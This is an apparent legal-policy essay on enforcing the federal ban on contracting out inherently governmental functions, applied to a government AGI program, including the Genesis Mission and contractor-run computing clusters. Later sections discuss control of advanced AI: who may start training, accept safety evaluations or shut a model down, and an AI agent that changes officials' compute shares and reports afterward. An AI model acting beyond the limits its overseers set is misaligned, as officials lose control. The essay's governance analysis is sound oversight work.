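Most employees have been less successful than the controllers. Between 1989 and 2002, three federal appeals courts, including the Sixth Circuit itself, refused to let employees or their unions challenge decisions to contract out their work. The judges reasoned that Congress had passed the relevant laws to encourage contracting, so employees trying to prevent it were outside the zone of interests those laws protected.

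In 2001 the Federal Circuit ruled against the American Federation of Government Employees and two of its members, who had sued over a decision to contract out three military supply depots. The court held that they were not interested parties because federal employees could not bid for the work, even though they might lose their jobs. A suit like the controllers' would now face the argument that it belongs in the Court of Federal Claims, where this ruling would probably defeat it.

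GAO also hears complaints about federal contracts, known as bid protests, but employees have had trouble with these too. Government Executive's *GAO dismisses security workers’ job competition protest* (2004) describes a protest by federal guards at the Agriculture Department. The department had compared the cost of keeping the guards with that of hiring a private firm, then ordered the service from an existing government-wide list of suppliers. Union officials claimed that it had inflated the guards' cost. GAO dismissed the protest because the department had never issued a formal solicitation, and GAO could hear only protests about solicitations and the awards made under them.

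Later in 2004, Congress allowed certain federal employees to protest the outcome of competitions between government staff and private firms under Circular A-76. But Congress has blocked new competitions since 2008, so employees have rarely used this right. It also would not help with new work, because giving a contractor a job that no federal employee has done does not displace anyone.

### Contractors fighting to keep the work

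Contractors have more money for litigation than most employees, but they usually sue to stop agencies from taking work back. The contractor Hallmark-Phoenix maintained vehicles for the Air Force at Patrick Air Force Base and Cape Canaveral. In November 2010 the Air Force told the company that it would not extend the contract and would give the work to civilian employees. According to Hallmark, Air Force officials admitted at a meeting that they had not strictly followed the insourcing guidelines.

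In *Hallmark-Phoenix 3, LLC v. United States* (2011), the company argued that the Air Force had violated two statutes. One required the Defense Department to use the least costly form of personnel consistent with its needs. The other, section 2463 of title 10, required it to consider using its own employees for contracted work, with special consideration for functions closely associated with inherently governmental ones. Judge Allegra dismissed the case.

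The judge doubted that Hallmark was a prospective bidder, because there was no solicitation and, if he overturned the decision, the Air Force might correct its paperwork and insource the work again. But he rested his ruling on the zone of interests. Congress had placed both statutes among requirements for reports and budget requests, which suggested to him that Congress itself meant to supervise the department. Congress had also written section 2463 to encourage the use of federal employees, so a contractor suing under that section was more likely to frustrate its purpose than to serve it.

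Allegra acknowledged that leaving the company without a remedy might seem unfair, but he quoted the Supreme Court's view that a plaintiff does not gain standing just because nobody else has it. This reasoning matters more for the ban than the dispute over vehicle maintenance does, because if Congress alone enforces section 2463, a union could not enforce it either when the Pentagon fails to consider its own employees for closely associated work.

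Other judges on the same court disagreed. Nine days earlier, in a nearly identical Air Force case brought by Santa Barbara Applied Research, a judge had held that the zone-of-interests test did not apply to bid protests. In a later case brought by Elmendorf Support Services, another judge apparently thought the test applied but was easy to pass, because a contractor has an interest in the government getting its calculations right. That judge called refereeing such debates "routine work for the courts."

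The Congressional Research Service found similar confusion over whether a contractor could still sue after its contract ended. Judges held in two cases that it could not. In a third, brought by Dellew Corporation, the Air Force had terminated the contract while the suit was pending, and the judge let the suit proceed. He indicated that a court could sometimes restore the old arrangement for the remaining months. Dellew still lost because insourcing saved a good deal of money even after he allowed for the Air Force's errors. No court in the surveyed insourcing suits ordered an agency to give the work back.

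In *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2014), the Supreme Court said that the zone-of-interests test is a question of what a statute means, not a separate doctrine of judicial restraint. Some of the terminology in Judge Allegra's opinion is therefore outdated, but a court would still have to decide whom Congress meant to protect.

Letting more of these suits proceed would do little to enforce the ban, because a contractor in Hallmark's position wants a court to find that its work is commercial. It has no reason to show that a government employee should have been doing the work.

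### Bid protests

A company that wants a contract has a little more reason to invoke the ban, because it might object to the part of the work reserved for the government and still compete for the rest. Brian Scott, a small contractor in Colorado, tried this in 2006 when he protested two Army solicitations to GAO. Both were for work in Iraq, one for cargo transport with armed escorts and the other for guarding a large base. He argued that the security work amounted to combat and said that if the Army removed it, he could provide the remaining services.

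Scott relied mainly on a Defense Department instruction and on the Anti-Pinkerton Act, an 1890s law against hiring the Pinkerton Detective Agency or similar organizations. By 2006, GAO and the courts read the Act as barring only "quasi-military armed forces" for hire. In *Brian X. Scott* (2006), GAO compared his claims with the work statements. The guards could defend themselves but not take part in offensive operations, and the escorts had to press a panic button to summon military help if attacked. GAO concluded that this was guard work and denied the protests.

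Scott had also called combat "uniquely governmental". GAO answered in a footnote that this argument failed because the services were not combat. As in its audits, GAO relied on how the contract described the work. It could not know what a guard would do in an attack, a problem OFPP later raised in its policy letter.

The decision helps show what a protest based on the ban would need, although it does not discuss section 7.503 of the FAR. GAO can consider only violations of procurement statutes and regulations, so breaking an agency's internal directive is generally not enough. GAO had dismissed two protests over insourcing, in 2009 and 2010, because the Pentagon guidance they relied on was only internal policy. It reviewed the Defense Department instruction because the department was writing the same policy into its purchasing regulations. A protest based on the ban in section 7.503 should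 therefore qualify, but one based only on Policy Letter 11-01 probably would not.

Protests can succeed against a contract the law plainly forbids. In *Individual Employed by Pinkerton Detective Agency May Not Be Employed by Government* (1976), GAO considered a firm's protest against an Air Force award for security guards. It found that the award violated the Anti-Pinkerton Act and recommended that the Air Force cancel it. Two years later, GAO adopted a court's much narrower reading of the Act.

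Scott went to the Court of Federal Claims in 2007 over another Iraq security contract, worth up to $475 million. Judge Miller (2007), in *Brian X. Scott v. United States*, found that he lacked standing because he had no substantial chance of winning the contract, even if the parts he considered illegal were removed. The Army estimated that the remaining work would need about 275 people and cost $38.5 million a year. Scott had $50,000 in savings, some equity in his house, no full-time employees and two small domestic contracts. He also had not submitted a proposal by the deadline.

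The judge was surely right that Scott could not have done the job. But under the same test, only a company able to perform a large contract can ask the court whether the contract is legal, and such a company would usually prefer to win it. If the company proved that the whole job was reserved for government employees, it would have paid for a lawsuit that eliminated the contract it wanted.

The Federal Circuit confirmed these limits in August 2025 in a case about artificial intelligence. Percipient.ai, which sells an AI platform, objected to a task order from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite imagery. The company had not bid, but according to Pillsbury's *No Bid, No Protest*, it alleged that the agency had failed to consider its product fairly, contrary to a statutory preference for commercial items. A panel of the court let the case proceed in 2024, but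 the full court reversed and held that only actual or prospective bidders can protest.

Four judges dissented and would have let anyone with an interest in an alleged violation of procurement law bring a protest, according to LexBlog. Judge Clevenger had earlier warned that thousands of subcontractors might sue and slow major programs, according to Blank Rome's *Federal Circuit Clarifies “Interested Party” Status in Percipient.ai v. United States*. Percipient.ai argued that the ruling blocked enforcement of a law Congress had enacted, according to Bloomberg Law's *Percipient.ai Asks SCOTUS to Address Off-the-Shelf Procurement* (2025).

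The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on January 12, 2026. Jenner & Block's *Supreme Court Declines Review in Percipient.ai* (2026) notes that the bidder requirement applies whatever statute the agency is accused of violating. The requirement would presumably also apply to a suit over inherently governmental functions.

Even a company that bids on the contract may not be able to enforce the rule. PubKGroup's *Courts, Boards, & GAO* describes a protest by CSI Aviation over a $915 million contract to support deportations. The Court of Federal Claims held that a protester must show it can perform the work. CSI had shown only that it could provide flights, not detention facilities, medical care or international coordination.

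Timing also limits protests. A company must object to the terms of a solicitation before proposals are due, and GAO does not hear protests about how an agency manages a contract after the award. A contract that was lawful when awarded can therefore come to violate the rule later without any company being able to protest.

### Members of the public and the Constitution

An ordinary citizen or taxpayer almost never has standing to sue the government for breaking its own contracting rules, because everyone shares the injury. Someone directly affected by a contractor's decision has a stronger case for standing. A person arrested by the contract police at Kwajalein Atoll, for instance, would have had an obvious injury. That person could also argue that the government had exceeded the Constitution's limits on delegating authority to private bodies.

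The Supreme Court applied that limit in *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), when it struck down a law that let most of the coal industry set wages and hours for the rest. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, it upheld a revised scheme in which private boards proposed coal prices and a government commission could approve, reject or change them. Under these rulings, private parties may help the government exercise its powers if they remain subordinate to an official body.

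In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (June 2025), the Court applied the same idea to a modern contracting arrangement. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) runs a fund that subsidizes telephone and internet service, and telecommunications companies must pay into it. A private nonprofit administers the fund and projects its costs, and the FCC uses those projections to set the companies' payments. Under the FCC's rules, the projections take effect if the commission does nothing for 14 days. The challengers argued that the FCC had handed its power to the nonprofit.

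The Court ruled for the FCC, six to three. It reasoned that the administrator only advises, because the commission appoints it, makes the rules it has to follow and can revise its projections. The decision leaves agencies wide latitude to use contractors. The Court looked mainly at who held the final authority, rather than at OFPP's question of whether officials have enough expertise to judge a contractor's work independently. An official who approves work without understanding it might well satisfy the Court's test.

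A constitutional ruling might not settle a contracting dispute. The Congressional Research Service concluded in 2014 that the executive branch could sometimes still contract out a function that a court had found inherently governmental under a constitutional test. Judges use such tests to answer other questions, and the purchasing rules have their own definition of "inherently governmental."

### Challenges under the FAIR Act

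Congress created one formal way for outsiders to dispute how an agency classifies its work. After OMB announces in the *Federal Register* that an agency's FAIR Act list of commercial activities is available, an interested party has 30 days to challenge the inclusion or omission of an activity. The agency has 28 days to answer. The challenger then has 10 days to appeal to the head of the agency, who normally has 10 more days to decide.

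The Act lets a wider range of parties complain than the bid protest laws do. A company that might bid for an activity can bring a challenge, and so can a trade association that represents such companies. Employees of a government organization that might compete to do the work can also bring one, as can the heads of their unions. A union can therefore argue that an activity on the list is inherently governmental, and a company can argue that an agency wrongly left an activity off.

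But the list covers only work that federal employees are doing, so nobody can use the procedure to complain that a contractor is performing an inherently governmental function. Even a successful challenge doesn't directly change who does the work, because the Act doesn't require agencies to contract out the activities they list. The agency itself decides both the challenge and any appeal. The Act exempts government corporations and agencies with fewer than 100 employees.

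A union might still gain from a challenge, because an agency that agreed a function was inherently governmental would find it harder to certify later that a contractor could do it.

### Whistleblowers and the False Claims Act

People inside a program are more likely than outsiders to notice that a contractor is making an official's decisions. Federal law protects government employees who report a violation of a law, rule or regulation, and similar laws protect many employees of contractors. The law that protects employees of civilian agencies' contractors does not apply to the intelligence agencies.

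A federal employee can take a disclosure to the Office of Special Counsel, as the small commission's employee did in 2015. If the office finds a substantial likelihood of wrongdoing, the head of the agency must investigate and report back. These laws help bring out information and protect the people who provide it, but neither the office nor the whistleblower can order the agency to replace the contractor.

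The False Claims Act gives insiders more power, because it lets a private person sue on the government's behalf. The plaintiff doesn't need to have been harmed personally, because the claim belongs to the government. The plaintiff does have to show that someone knowingly made a false claim for government money, or knowingly used a false statement to get one paid. Violators owe three times the government's losses plus penalties, and the plaintiff usually receives between 15 and 30 percent of the recovery.

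Most violations of the ban involve no lie by the contractor. The agency wrote the work statement, certified that the work was lawful and got what it asked for. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that a false statement about compliance violates the False Claims Act only if it is material to the government's decision to pay. If officials paid despite knowing of the violation, that is strong evidence that it was not material. The Act could still reach a contractor that hid its role or falsely reported that officials had made the decisions, but it applies poorly to an arrangement that both sides understood and wanted.

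### Congress or the courts

Judge Allegra made the best practical case for leaving enforcement to Congress. Congress sets agencies' budgets and the number of people they can hire, so it can weigh a staffing decision against the agency's other needs, while a court considers one contract at a time. He worried that a single insourcing decision might produce a dozen suits over several years, while the new government employees waited to learn whether they would keep their jobs. The air traffic controllers' case supports him in one respect, because Congress settled in one amendment a question that the courts had been sending back and forth since 1998.

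But Congress has its own conflict of interest, because it has helped impose the limits on federal hiring that push agencies toward contractors. Strict enforcement would often require it to pay for more employees or give up part of a program. Congress has also tolerated long delays in compliance, as it did with the military departments' overdue inventory plans.

Careful design could answer some of the objections to lawsuits. A right to sue could come with a short deadline, as bid protests do. GAO has to decide a protest within 100 days, and agencies have long planned their purchases around the possibility of one. Judge Allegra's concern about contractors frustrating a law meant to help federal employees would not apply if the employees held the right to sue.

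A harder problem is that lawsuits would work best where the ban is already clearest. A court can readily decide whether contractors may make arrests, and the person arrested could bring the case. When contractors draft policies or evaluate other contractors, they injure nobody in particular, and a judge would have to find out how well an official understood the work before approving it. GAO's auditors often could not establish this even with full access to the files. A ruling against the agency might also achieve little if the agency had nobody to take over the work, a problem the Army had with its systems coordinators.

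A narrow right to sue still looks worthwhile. Congress could let federal employees' unions and qualified companies ask a court, before the award, to review the agency's written determination that a contract contains no inherently governmental functions. The judge would decide only whether the agency had seriously considered the question, and would send the contract back if it had not. This review would probably have caught the FAA in 1993, before the contractors started work, but it would miss a contractor whose role grew after the award.

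Such a right would be useful only if agencies published these determinations, since outsiders cannot challenge a determination they have not seen. Publication would cost little and would help even without lawsuits, because auditors and congressional staff could compare what an agency certified with what the contractor did.

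## Which AGI program decisions and contracts the rule would cover

The ban on contracting out inherently governmental functions covers contracts for services, so how much of an AGI program it covered would depend on the kinds of agreement the government signed with AI companies. The ban would apply if the Energy Department paid a company to run a government laboratory, but probably not if the same company lent the department its models under a partnership agreement, even if officials came to depend on the company just as much.

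### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission, an Energy Department effort to speed up science with AI, is a useful real case. President Trump launched it on November 24, 2025, with an executive order that compared it to the Manhattan Project. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), requires the Energy Secretary to set up and operate a computing platform capable of "large-scale model training". The platform must also include AI agents that evaluate experiments and automate research. The order states scientific discovery as its goal and does not mention AGI.

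Sokhansanj and Arnold (2025) write in *The Genesis Mission Executive Order* that the order could not create new funding or legal authority, so the mission's full vision would depend on Congress, other agencies and private partners. They thought the order fitted an earlier act that gave the department $150 million, available through September 2026, for work on AI models. That act calls for "self-improving" models, which brings the program somewhat closer to AGI research than the order alone suggests.

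Darío Gil, the Department of Energy's under secretary for science, leads the Genesis Mission, which aims to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*. The department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) reports 297 projects in the first year. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's current name for AI of every kind.) The October awards included $159 million for second-phase projects, according to Graham (2026), in *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*.

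AI companies take part in the Genesis Mission in several ways. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI among those that signed memorandums of understanding. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that 11 partners committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to the mission's consortium in October 2026. Nvidia promised $1 billion of that and OpenAI $200 million. More companies than universities, national laboratories or nonprofits took part in the first 278 team awards.

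The mission also relies on the national laboratories, and contractors run most of them. The ban covers those contracts, but it probably does not cover most of what the AI companies have given or promised.

### Management and operating contracts

Under a management and operating contract, a company or university runs a government-owned facility, such as a national laboratory. The ban applies to these contracts because the FAR counts operating government property as a service and the ban has no exception for laboratories.

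The FAR also sets separate limits on these contracts. An agency may not authorize one for:

- directing, supervising or controlling government personnel, except in connection with training;
- using police or regulatory powers in the government's name, apart from guarding the site;
- determining basic government policies;
- the agency's own day-to-day staff or management functions;
- work that the agency could accomplish better by letting a company use or rent government property.

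All five limits appear in the codified *17.603 Limitations* (2026). A line-by-line comparison in Schwabe's *Part 17* (2025) shows that they also remain, almost word for word, in the interim text of the FAR overhaul. Nearly all agencies have adopted the interim versions of the FAR's parts, according to *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*. The FAR Council proposed a new Part 17 on September 18, 2026 and took comments until October 19, but gave no date for a final rule.

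Several of these limits would matter in an AGI program. Government researchers who joined a company-run laboratory could not take orders from its managers. The company could not decide on the government's behalf which private developers may release their models. If a company only wanted time on a government computer to train its own model, the department should generally rent the machine out. The ban on reserved work would then cover little of the arrangement, because the government would not be buying a service.

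However, the agency head's approval makes these limits very hard to enforce. The agency head must authorize each contract in writing, and the FAR treats that authorization as sufficient proof that the contract respects all five limits. Nobody could invalidate the authorization by showing that the company was in fact determining basic government policy. This provides some accountability, because a cabinet secretary has to sign and cannot delegate the job. The authorization is proof of compliance only with these five limits, so the general ban still applies.

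The overhaul dropped a criterion that could have mattered a great deal for AI companies. The older text describes management and operating work as "wholly or at least substantially separate from the contractor's other business". A company that ran a government cluster while training commercial models with the same staff and methods would fit that description poorly. Under the interim text, contracting officers must still make sure the agency has adequately addressed conflicts of interest, but they need not consider whether the two businesses are separate.

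The interim text does keep a safeguard that suits an AGI program well. Before the award, contracting officers must make sure that officials will have "broad and continuing rights" to intervene in the company's technical and management decisions. They must also review the contract at least every five years, though that is a long time in AI. According to the same section, the government often has limited ability to replace such a contractor, so the right to intervene may matter more than the threat of ending the contract.

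### Service contracts and other transactions

The simplest case is an ordinary service contract, in which an agency hires a company to train models, test them or advise officials. The ban would apply in full, and the agency would have to determine in writing that none of the work was inherently governmental. The FAR also treats research and development as a service, so calling the program research would not avoid the ban.

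The ban probably would not cover an "other transaction," an agreement that is not a procurement contract, grant, or cooperative agreement. Congress has let certain agencies, including the Defense and Energy departments, use these agreements mainly for research and prototypes, partly to attract companies unwilling to follow federal purchasing rules. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) generally does not apply to them, so neither does its ban on contracting out work reserved for the government. In June 2025, the Pentagon used one worth up to $200 million to have OpenAI develop prototype AI tools. Under defense law, a successful prototype can lead to a production agreement without another competition if the agency chose the original company competitively.

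The general ban is in the FAR, not in the FAIR Act, so it does not apply when an agency lawfully uses an agreement that the FAR does not cover. One could argue that it should apply, because the work is just as closely tied to the public interest under either kind of agreement.

Other limits would still apply. Only an official with the proper authority can bind the United States, whatever the agreement is called, and a company cannot take over a decision that a statute gives to the Energy Secretary. The Constitution also limits the delegation of power to private parties, though the Supreme Court has applied those limits leniently. These limits keep the formal decision with officials, but they would do less to stop an official from signing whatever the company recommends, which is the problem that OFPP's guidance on contractors tries to address.

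An agency could write the missing rule into the agreement by listing the decisions that only officials may make. This would take little effort, and the agency could enforce the rule as a term of the agreement. But the officials who chose an other transaction for its flexibility would have to want the restriction.

### Grants, licenses and partnerships

The ban does not cover grants or cooperative agreements. Under a 1977 statute, an agency must use a procurement contract when its main purpose is to acquire something for the government's direct benefit or use. It uses a grant when it mainly wants to support a public purpose, such as university research, and a cooperative agreement when it also expects to be substantially involved in the work.

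Leaving grants outside the rule is usually sensible, because a university that studies neural networks with federal money makes no decisions for the government. The 1977 statute is the main limit on abuse. Under it, the Energy Department could not properly use a grant to have a company run the department's own AI program. OFPP's policy letter also reserves the choice of grant recipients for officials.

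The Genesis team awards probably belong mostly in this category. They came from a $293 million funding opportunity that required large teams to have a private-sector partner, as Wilkinson reported. A company on one of these teams might strongly influence the research, but it would not ordinarily make the department's decisions.

A license to a company's model is harder to classify. It resembles the purchase of a product if the government downloads the model and runs it on its own computers, but it looks much more like a service if the company hosts the model and its engineers adapt it for the agency. The FAR's section on the ban mentions only contracts for services, but the interim *FAR Overhaul* text also makes the agency head responsible for ensuring that no contract of any kind leads to a contractor performing inherently governmental functions. An agency therefore could not safely avoid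 the ban by calling a service a license.

A license could still give a company a lot of control without breaking the rule. The company might decide when to update the model, when to retire it and which uses to allow. These are decisions about its own product, so it would not be performing a government function, even if an agency had built an important program around the model. The agency's main protection is the license itself, which could include a permanent copy, advance notice of changes and the right to run its own tests, but the agency would have to bargain for these terms before it came to depend on the model.

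In a voluntary partnership, the government might not buy anything. A memorandum of understanding usually just records what each side hopes to do. A cooperative research and development agreement lets a federal laboratory and a company share staff, equipment and results, but the laboratory cannot pay the company. The Genesis order directs the Energy Secretary to develop standard agreements of this kind, as well as agreements for sharing data and models.

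The ban does not apply to these partnerships unless they also involve a contract for services. The order, as published in the Federal Register, requires the Secretary to have clear policies on who owns the results, strict security standards for outside partners, and procedures for vetting anyone who seeks access. But it gives outsiders no rights they could enforce in court. Federal law also generally bars agencies from accepting voluntary services that no statute authorizes, except in emergencies. That may restrict donated labor, but it less clearly applies to donated computing credits.

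Sokhansanj and Arnold saw a related gap in the mission's oversight. Federal rules can clearly govern research the government funds, but AI platforms that companies build for themselves might be entirely outside federal oversight. If an AGI program depended on such a platform, the most important technical decisions might fall under neither the ban nor the partnership agreement.

### Six decisions at a government cluster

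Suppose the Energy Department owns a large computing cluster and pays an AI company to run it under a management and operating contract. The department wants to train a model more capable than any on the market and will own the result. The ban clearly applies, so the company may do the technical work but may not make the decisions reserved for officials.

The FAR's lists do not mention AI, so the department would have to reason from the nearest examples.

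| Decision | Nearest FAR example | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Start a large training run | Determining agency policy | The company may decide within a plan that officials approved |
| Allocate computing power | Determining program priorities for budget requests | Officials divide it among programs, and the company schedules jobs |
| Accept a safety evaluation | Accepting or rejecting contractor products or services | Officials decide if the evaluation is owed to the government |
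| Release the model to the military | Deciding what government property to dispose of, and on what terms | Officials decide |
| Share the model with an ally | Conducting foreign relations | Officials decide |
| Shut the model down | Ordering changes in a contract, or terminating it | The company may stop it in an emergency, but officials decide whether to end the project |

The rule covers decisions about a finished model more clearly than the decision to build it. That is unfortunate, because the company has already created a dangerous model by the time officials decide who may use it.

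There is a good argument that **starting a large training run** is a technical decision. OFPP lets contractors choose among research alternatives within the scope of their contracts, and a training run is a kind of experiment. The Congressional Research Service made a similar point about weapons in 2010. It thought people who called weapons manufacturing inherently governmental were confusing a good reason for the government to make its own weapons with a legal duty to do so.

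The opposing argument is that a large enough training run amounts to a policy decision. It might use most of the year's computing budget, or produce a system far more capable than officials had agreed to build. The company would then have committed the government to one course of action when others were available, which is how OFPP's discretion test defines work reserved for federal employees. Siegfried Hecker's view that developing nuclear weapons was an inherently governmental function supports this argument, although the government used contractors for that too.

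The technical reading seems right for a run that follows an approved plan, provided that the plan limits the run's size and specifies when the company must stop and ask. Without such a plan, an official should approve the run. The model's danger would not settle the question by itself, because OFPP rejected a test that would have reserved work for federal employees based on risk.

**Allocating computing power.** Under the FAR, only government employees may decide program priorities "for budget requests". Read literally, this does not cover computing time. But computing power might be scarcer than money in an AGI program, and dividing it between weapons research and medicine would set priorities much as a budget does. The FAIR Act also reserves ultimate control over federal property for government employees, and the government owns the cluster.

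The FAR lets contractors sell government property at prices within ranges that the agency sets. A similar compromise could work for the cluster, with officials deciding each program's share and the company scheduling the jobs. The Energy Department already delegates much of this work. Argonne and Oak Ridge, two contractor-run laboratories, manage a program that awards up to 60 percent of the time on their leading supercomputers. The program follows department policy and uses outside reviewers, but it shows that the department does not reserve every allocation decision for its own officials.

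If the contract requires the company to deliver a safety evaluation, a government official has to accept or reject it. The company or an independent laboratory may run the tests and recommend whether to accept it. The FAR lists inspection services and evaluating another contractor's performance as functions closely associated with inherently governmental ones, so the department would need to supervise that work more carefully than usual.

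How the rule applies is less clear if the company hires its own evaluator. The FAR's entry covers prime contracts, which the government signs directly, so the company could accept a subcontractor's report and carry on training, arguably as ordinary management of a subcontract. But if the government had made a passing result the condition for continuing, the company would in effect be giving the government's approval, which is closer to the FAR's entry on approving federal licenses and inspections. The department could avoid this problem by requiring the company to deliver every such evaluation and wait for an official to accept it. The ban does not require the department to ask for any evaluation.

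**Releasing the model to the military.** The FAR's entry on government property fits this decision better than its entry on military command, because handing over a model is not the same as commanding troops. An Energy official would decide whether to provide the model and on what terms. The FAR also reserves decisions about what the government acquires for government officials, so a defense official would decide whether to take it. The company could prepare the model, install it and train its users.

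The answer changes if the company owns the model, because the company could then itself offer the model to the Pentagon as an ordinary business decision. The Genesis order leaves ownership and licensing to policies that the Energy Secretary must write, so those policies might affect who controls a model's release more than the ban does.

**Sharing the model with an ally** is the easiest case, because the FAR reserves conducting foreign relations and determining foreign policy for the government. The Congressional Research Service noted that the Constitution also gives the President the power to conduct foreign affairs. The Genesis Mission has followed this rule so far, at least formally. The Department of Energy's *United States and Japan Announce Historic $1 Billion Partnership* describes an agreement between the department and two Japanese ministries that made Japan the mission's first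 international partner.

The company's engineers could still explain the model to their foreign counterparts once officials had agreed to share it. But a technical meeting could turn into a negotiation over what else the ally might receive. GAO had a similar concern about the nuclear security contractor whose job included meeting foreign officials to seek greater access. If the company owned the model, a sale to the ally would raise export control questions instead.

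**Shutting the model down.** An operator who sees a system behaving dangerously should be able to stop it without waiting for an official. The ban allows this, as long as the department has set out when operators may act. Energy Department safety rules already let contractor workers stop work when they discover an imminent danger. Restarting the system might need more scrutiny, because the person who restarts it is deciding that the danger has passed.

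A permanent shutdown, by contrast, would change or end the work that the government had ordered, and the FAR reserves both of those decisions for officials. If officials wanted to stop and the company refused, the company would also be making a decision that belonged to the government. But the ban only determines who may decide, and does not require the department to have the passwords, staff or physical access to carry out a shutdown over the company's objections. The department would have to get those through the "broad and continuing rights" that a management and operating contract must include.

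The department would also have to keep its classifications up to date, because the FAR requires a new written determination after the award only if the statement of work changes. If the statement covered "advanced AI research" in general, the company could move from modest scientific models to AGI without triggering a new determination.

### When an AI system does the reserved work

An AI system might eventually make some of these decisions itself. Under the Genesis order, AI agents are to "explore design spaces, evaluate experimental outcomes, and automate workflows". Most of that is research technique, which contractors may already choose. A harder case would be an agent that divided computing time between two federal programs or decided that a new model had passed its safety tests.

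The FAR's ban deals with contractors and does not mention AI. If a company operates an AI agent as part of its service, the sensible reading is that the company is performing the work the agent does, even if no employee chose the particular result. Otherwise the company could avoid the ban by automating the job.

The answer is less clear if a government employee uses the system. The FAR forbids contractors to draft congressional testimony, for example, so an agency breaks the rule if a company's employee writes the testimony with the help of a language model. But if an official gets the same text from the same model under a license, the official has probably just used a tool, and there may be no violation, even though the company's influence on the testimony could be just as large.

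One could read the FAIR Act more strictly, because it defines inherently governmental functions as work for federal employees, and an AI system is not an employee, whoever owns it. Under that reading, an official could use AI for advice but could not let it decide. But the Act contains no general ban, and the FAR's ban covers only contracts, so the FAR's ban probably would not cover a government-built system running on government computers.

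OFPP's discretion test for contractors is a reasonable way to judge these systems, even where it does not strictly apply. An agent could pass if it assigned jobs under officials' oversight and within the shares of a cluster they had set, but probably not if it changed those shares and sent officials a summary afterward. The warning about rubber stamps also matters more here, because an AI system can produce recommendations much faster than an official can check them.

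OMB has focused mainly on AI's effects on people. Its April 2025 memorandum on agencies' use of AI, M-25-21, sets minimum practices for "high-impact" uses, in which a system's output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect, for example, people's rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems before using them, monitor them and provide suitable human oversight. The practices apply whether an agency or a contractor built the system, which fills part of the gap in the FAR. But agencies can waive the practices in some circumstances, and the memorandum does not cover AI in national security systems, where an AGI program might well do much of its work.

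In *Regulating by Robot* (2017), Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argued that agencies could use machine learning under existing law. They reasoned that courts distrust delegation to private parties partly because those parties have their own interests, whereas an algorithm optimizes an objective that officials have specified. Their argument is fairly convincing for a system that an agency designs for one task, but less so for a general-purpose model, because the company that trains the model makes many of the choices about how it behaves.

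In *Procurement as Policy* (2019), Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger argued that the design of a machine-learning system can settle questions of policy, and that agencies often leave these questions to vendors because they treat the system as an ordinary purchase. On their account, a vendor may have made part of the decision before any official uses the product. The FAR's written determination is poorly suited to catching this, because it covers the functions the contractor will perform, not the choices built into its product.

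An agency could improve the determination without a new rule by making the requesting office list the decisions the system will make or recommend, the official who can overrule each one, and the design choices that officials have reviewed. For an AGI program, this list would need regular updates because a new model version might be able to take over decisions that nobody expected to automate when the agency signed the contract.

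## Whether the rule would hold inside an AGI program

Even if the ban clearly applied to an AGI program, as it would if the Energy Department paid a company to run a government computing cluster, it could fail without anyone meaning to break it. Officials might sign every decision while the company in effect made them. To prevent this, someone has to notice what is happening, know enough to decide differently, act in time and make the company comply. An AGI program's secrecy, technical difficulty, speed and dependence on a few suppliers would each make this harder.

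### Secrecy

A classified program would still need a written determination that its contracts included no reserved work, because section 7.503 of the FAR has no exception for secrecy. But far fewer people could check that determination. Watchdog groups could not read the job advertisements that helped them find doubtful contracts elsewhere, and unions and rival companies might not know the contracts existed.

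Official auditors could also lose some access. GAO has a broad legal right to agency records, but it cannot sue for records about activities the President has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. The Defense Secretary can block an audit by the department's inspector general to protect certain sensitive information, such as operational plans, though Congress must then be told. The Energy Secretary has no comparable power, so a secret program would probably be easier to audit in the Energy Department.

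People with security clearances could still review an AGI program's contracting. GAO examined the nuclear security agency's support contracts even though much of that agency's work is secret, and an inspector general can also use cleared staff. The public would have to take more of their findings on trust.

Something similar already happens at private AI companies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose whether its findings depended on redacted material. An auditor of a secret government program should have at least the same rights.

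### Technical knowledge held by the contractor

An AGI program would struggle to find the in-house experts that Policy Letter 11-01 calls for, because many of the people who understand the most advanced models work for the companies that build them. A government official would still have the formal power to accept or reject a safety evaluation, but an official who could not tell a good evaluation from a bad one would probably follow the company's recommendation, much as NASA relied on Boeing's analysis of the *Columbia* foam strike.

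Hiring experts would help but might not settle every question. METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain about how to put that evidence together. If specialists with unusually good access can be this unsure, an official who reads the company's summary has little chance of spotting a mistaken conclusion.

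Officials would keep some useful powers that require less expertise. They could refuse to approve a model until a second team had repeated the tests, and they could set the passing standard before the company had a result to defend. Scientists from another national laboratory could repeat the tests. Most of these scientists would also be contractors, so they could recommend a decision but not make it.

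Officials should also be free to question the company's engineers without its permission. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that employees show outside researchers what they are missing. An agency could include this right in a management and operating contract, which must already give officials broad rights to intervene.

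### Decisions faster than contract review

Most of the rule's checks follow the government's purchasing schedule, and reviews after a contract is awarded may be one to five years apart. But in an AGI program, the company might make important technical choices every day. AI systems that do research could shorten the time between those choices, and NPR described Anthropic as already using AI to speed up model development significantly.

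Checks that depend on reviewing each decision, or on finding mistakes a year later, would work poorly. Limits agreed in advance would work better, such as a cap on the size of a training run or a rule that the company must ask before giving a model access to outside networks. Triggering reviews at a set amount of computing power has an advantage over scheduling them by date, because the next review comes sooner if the work speeds up.

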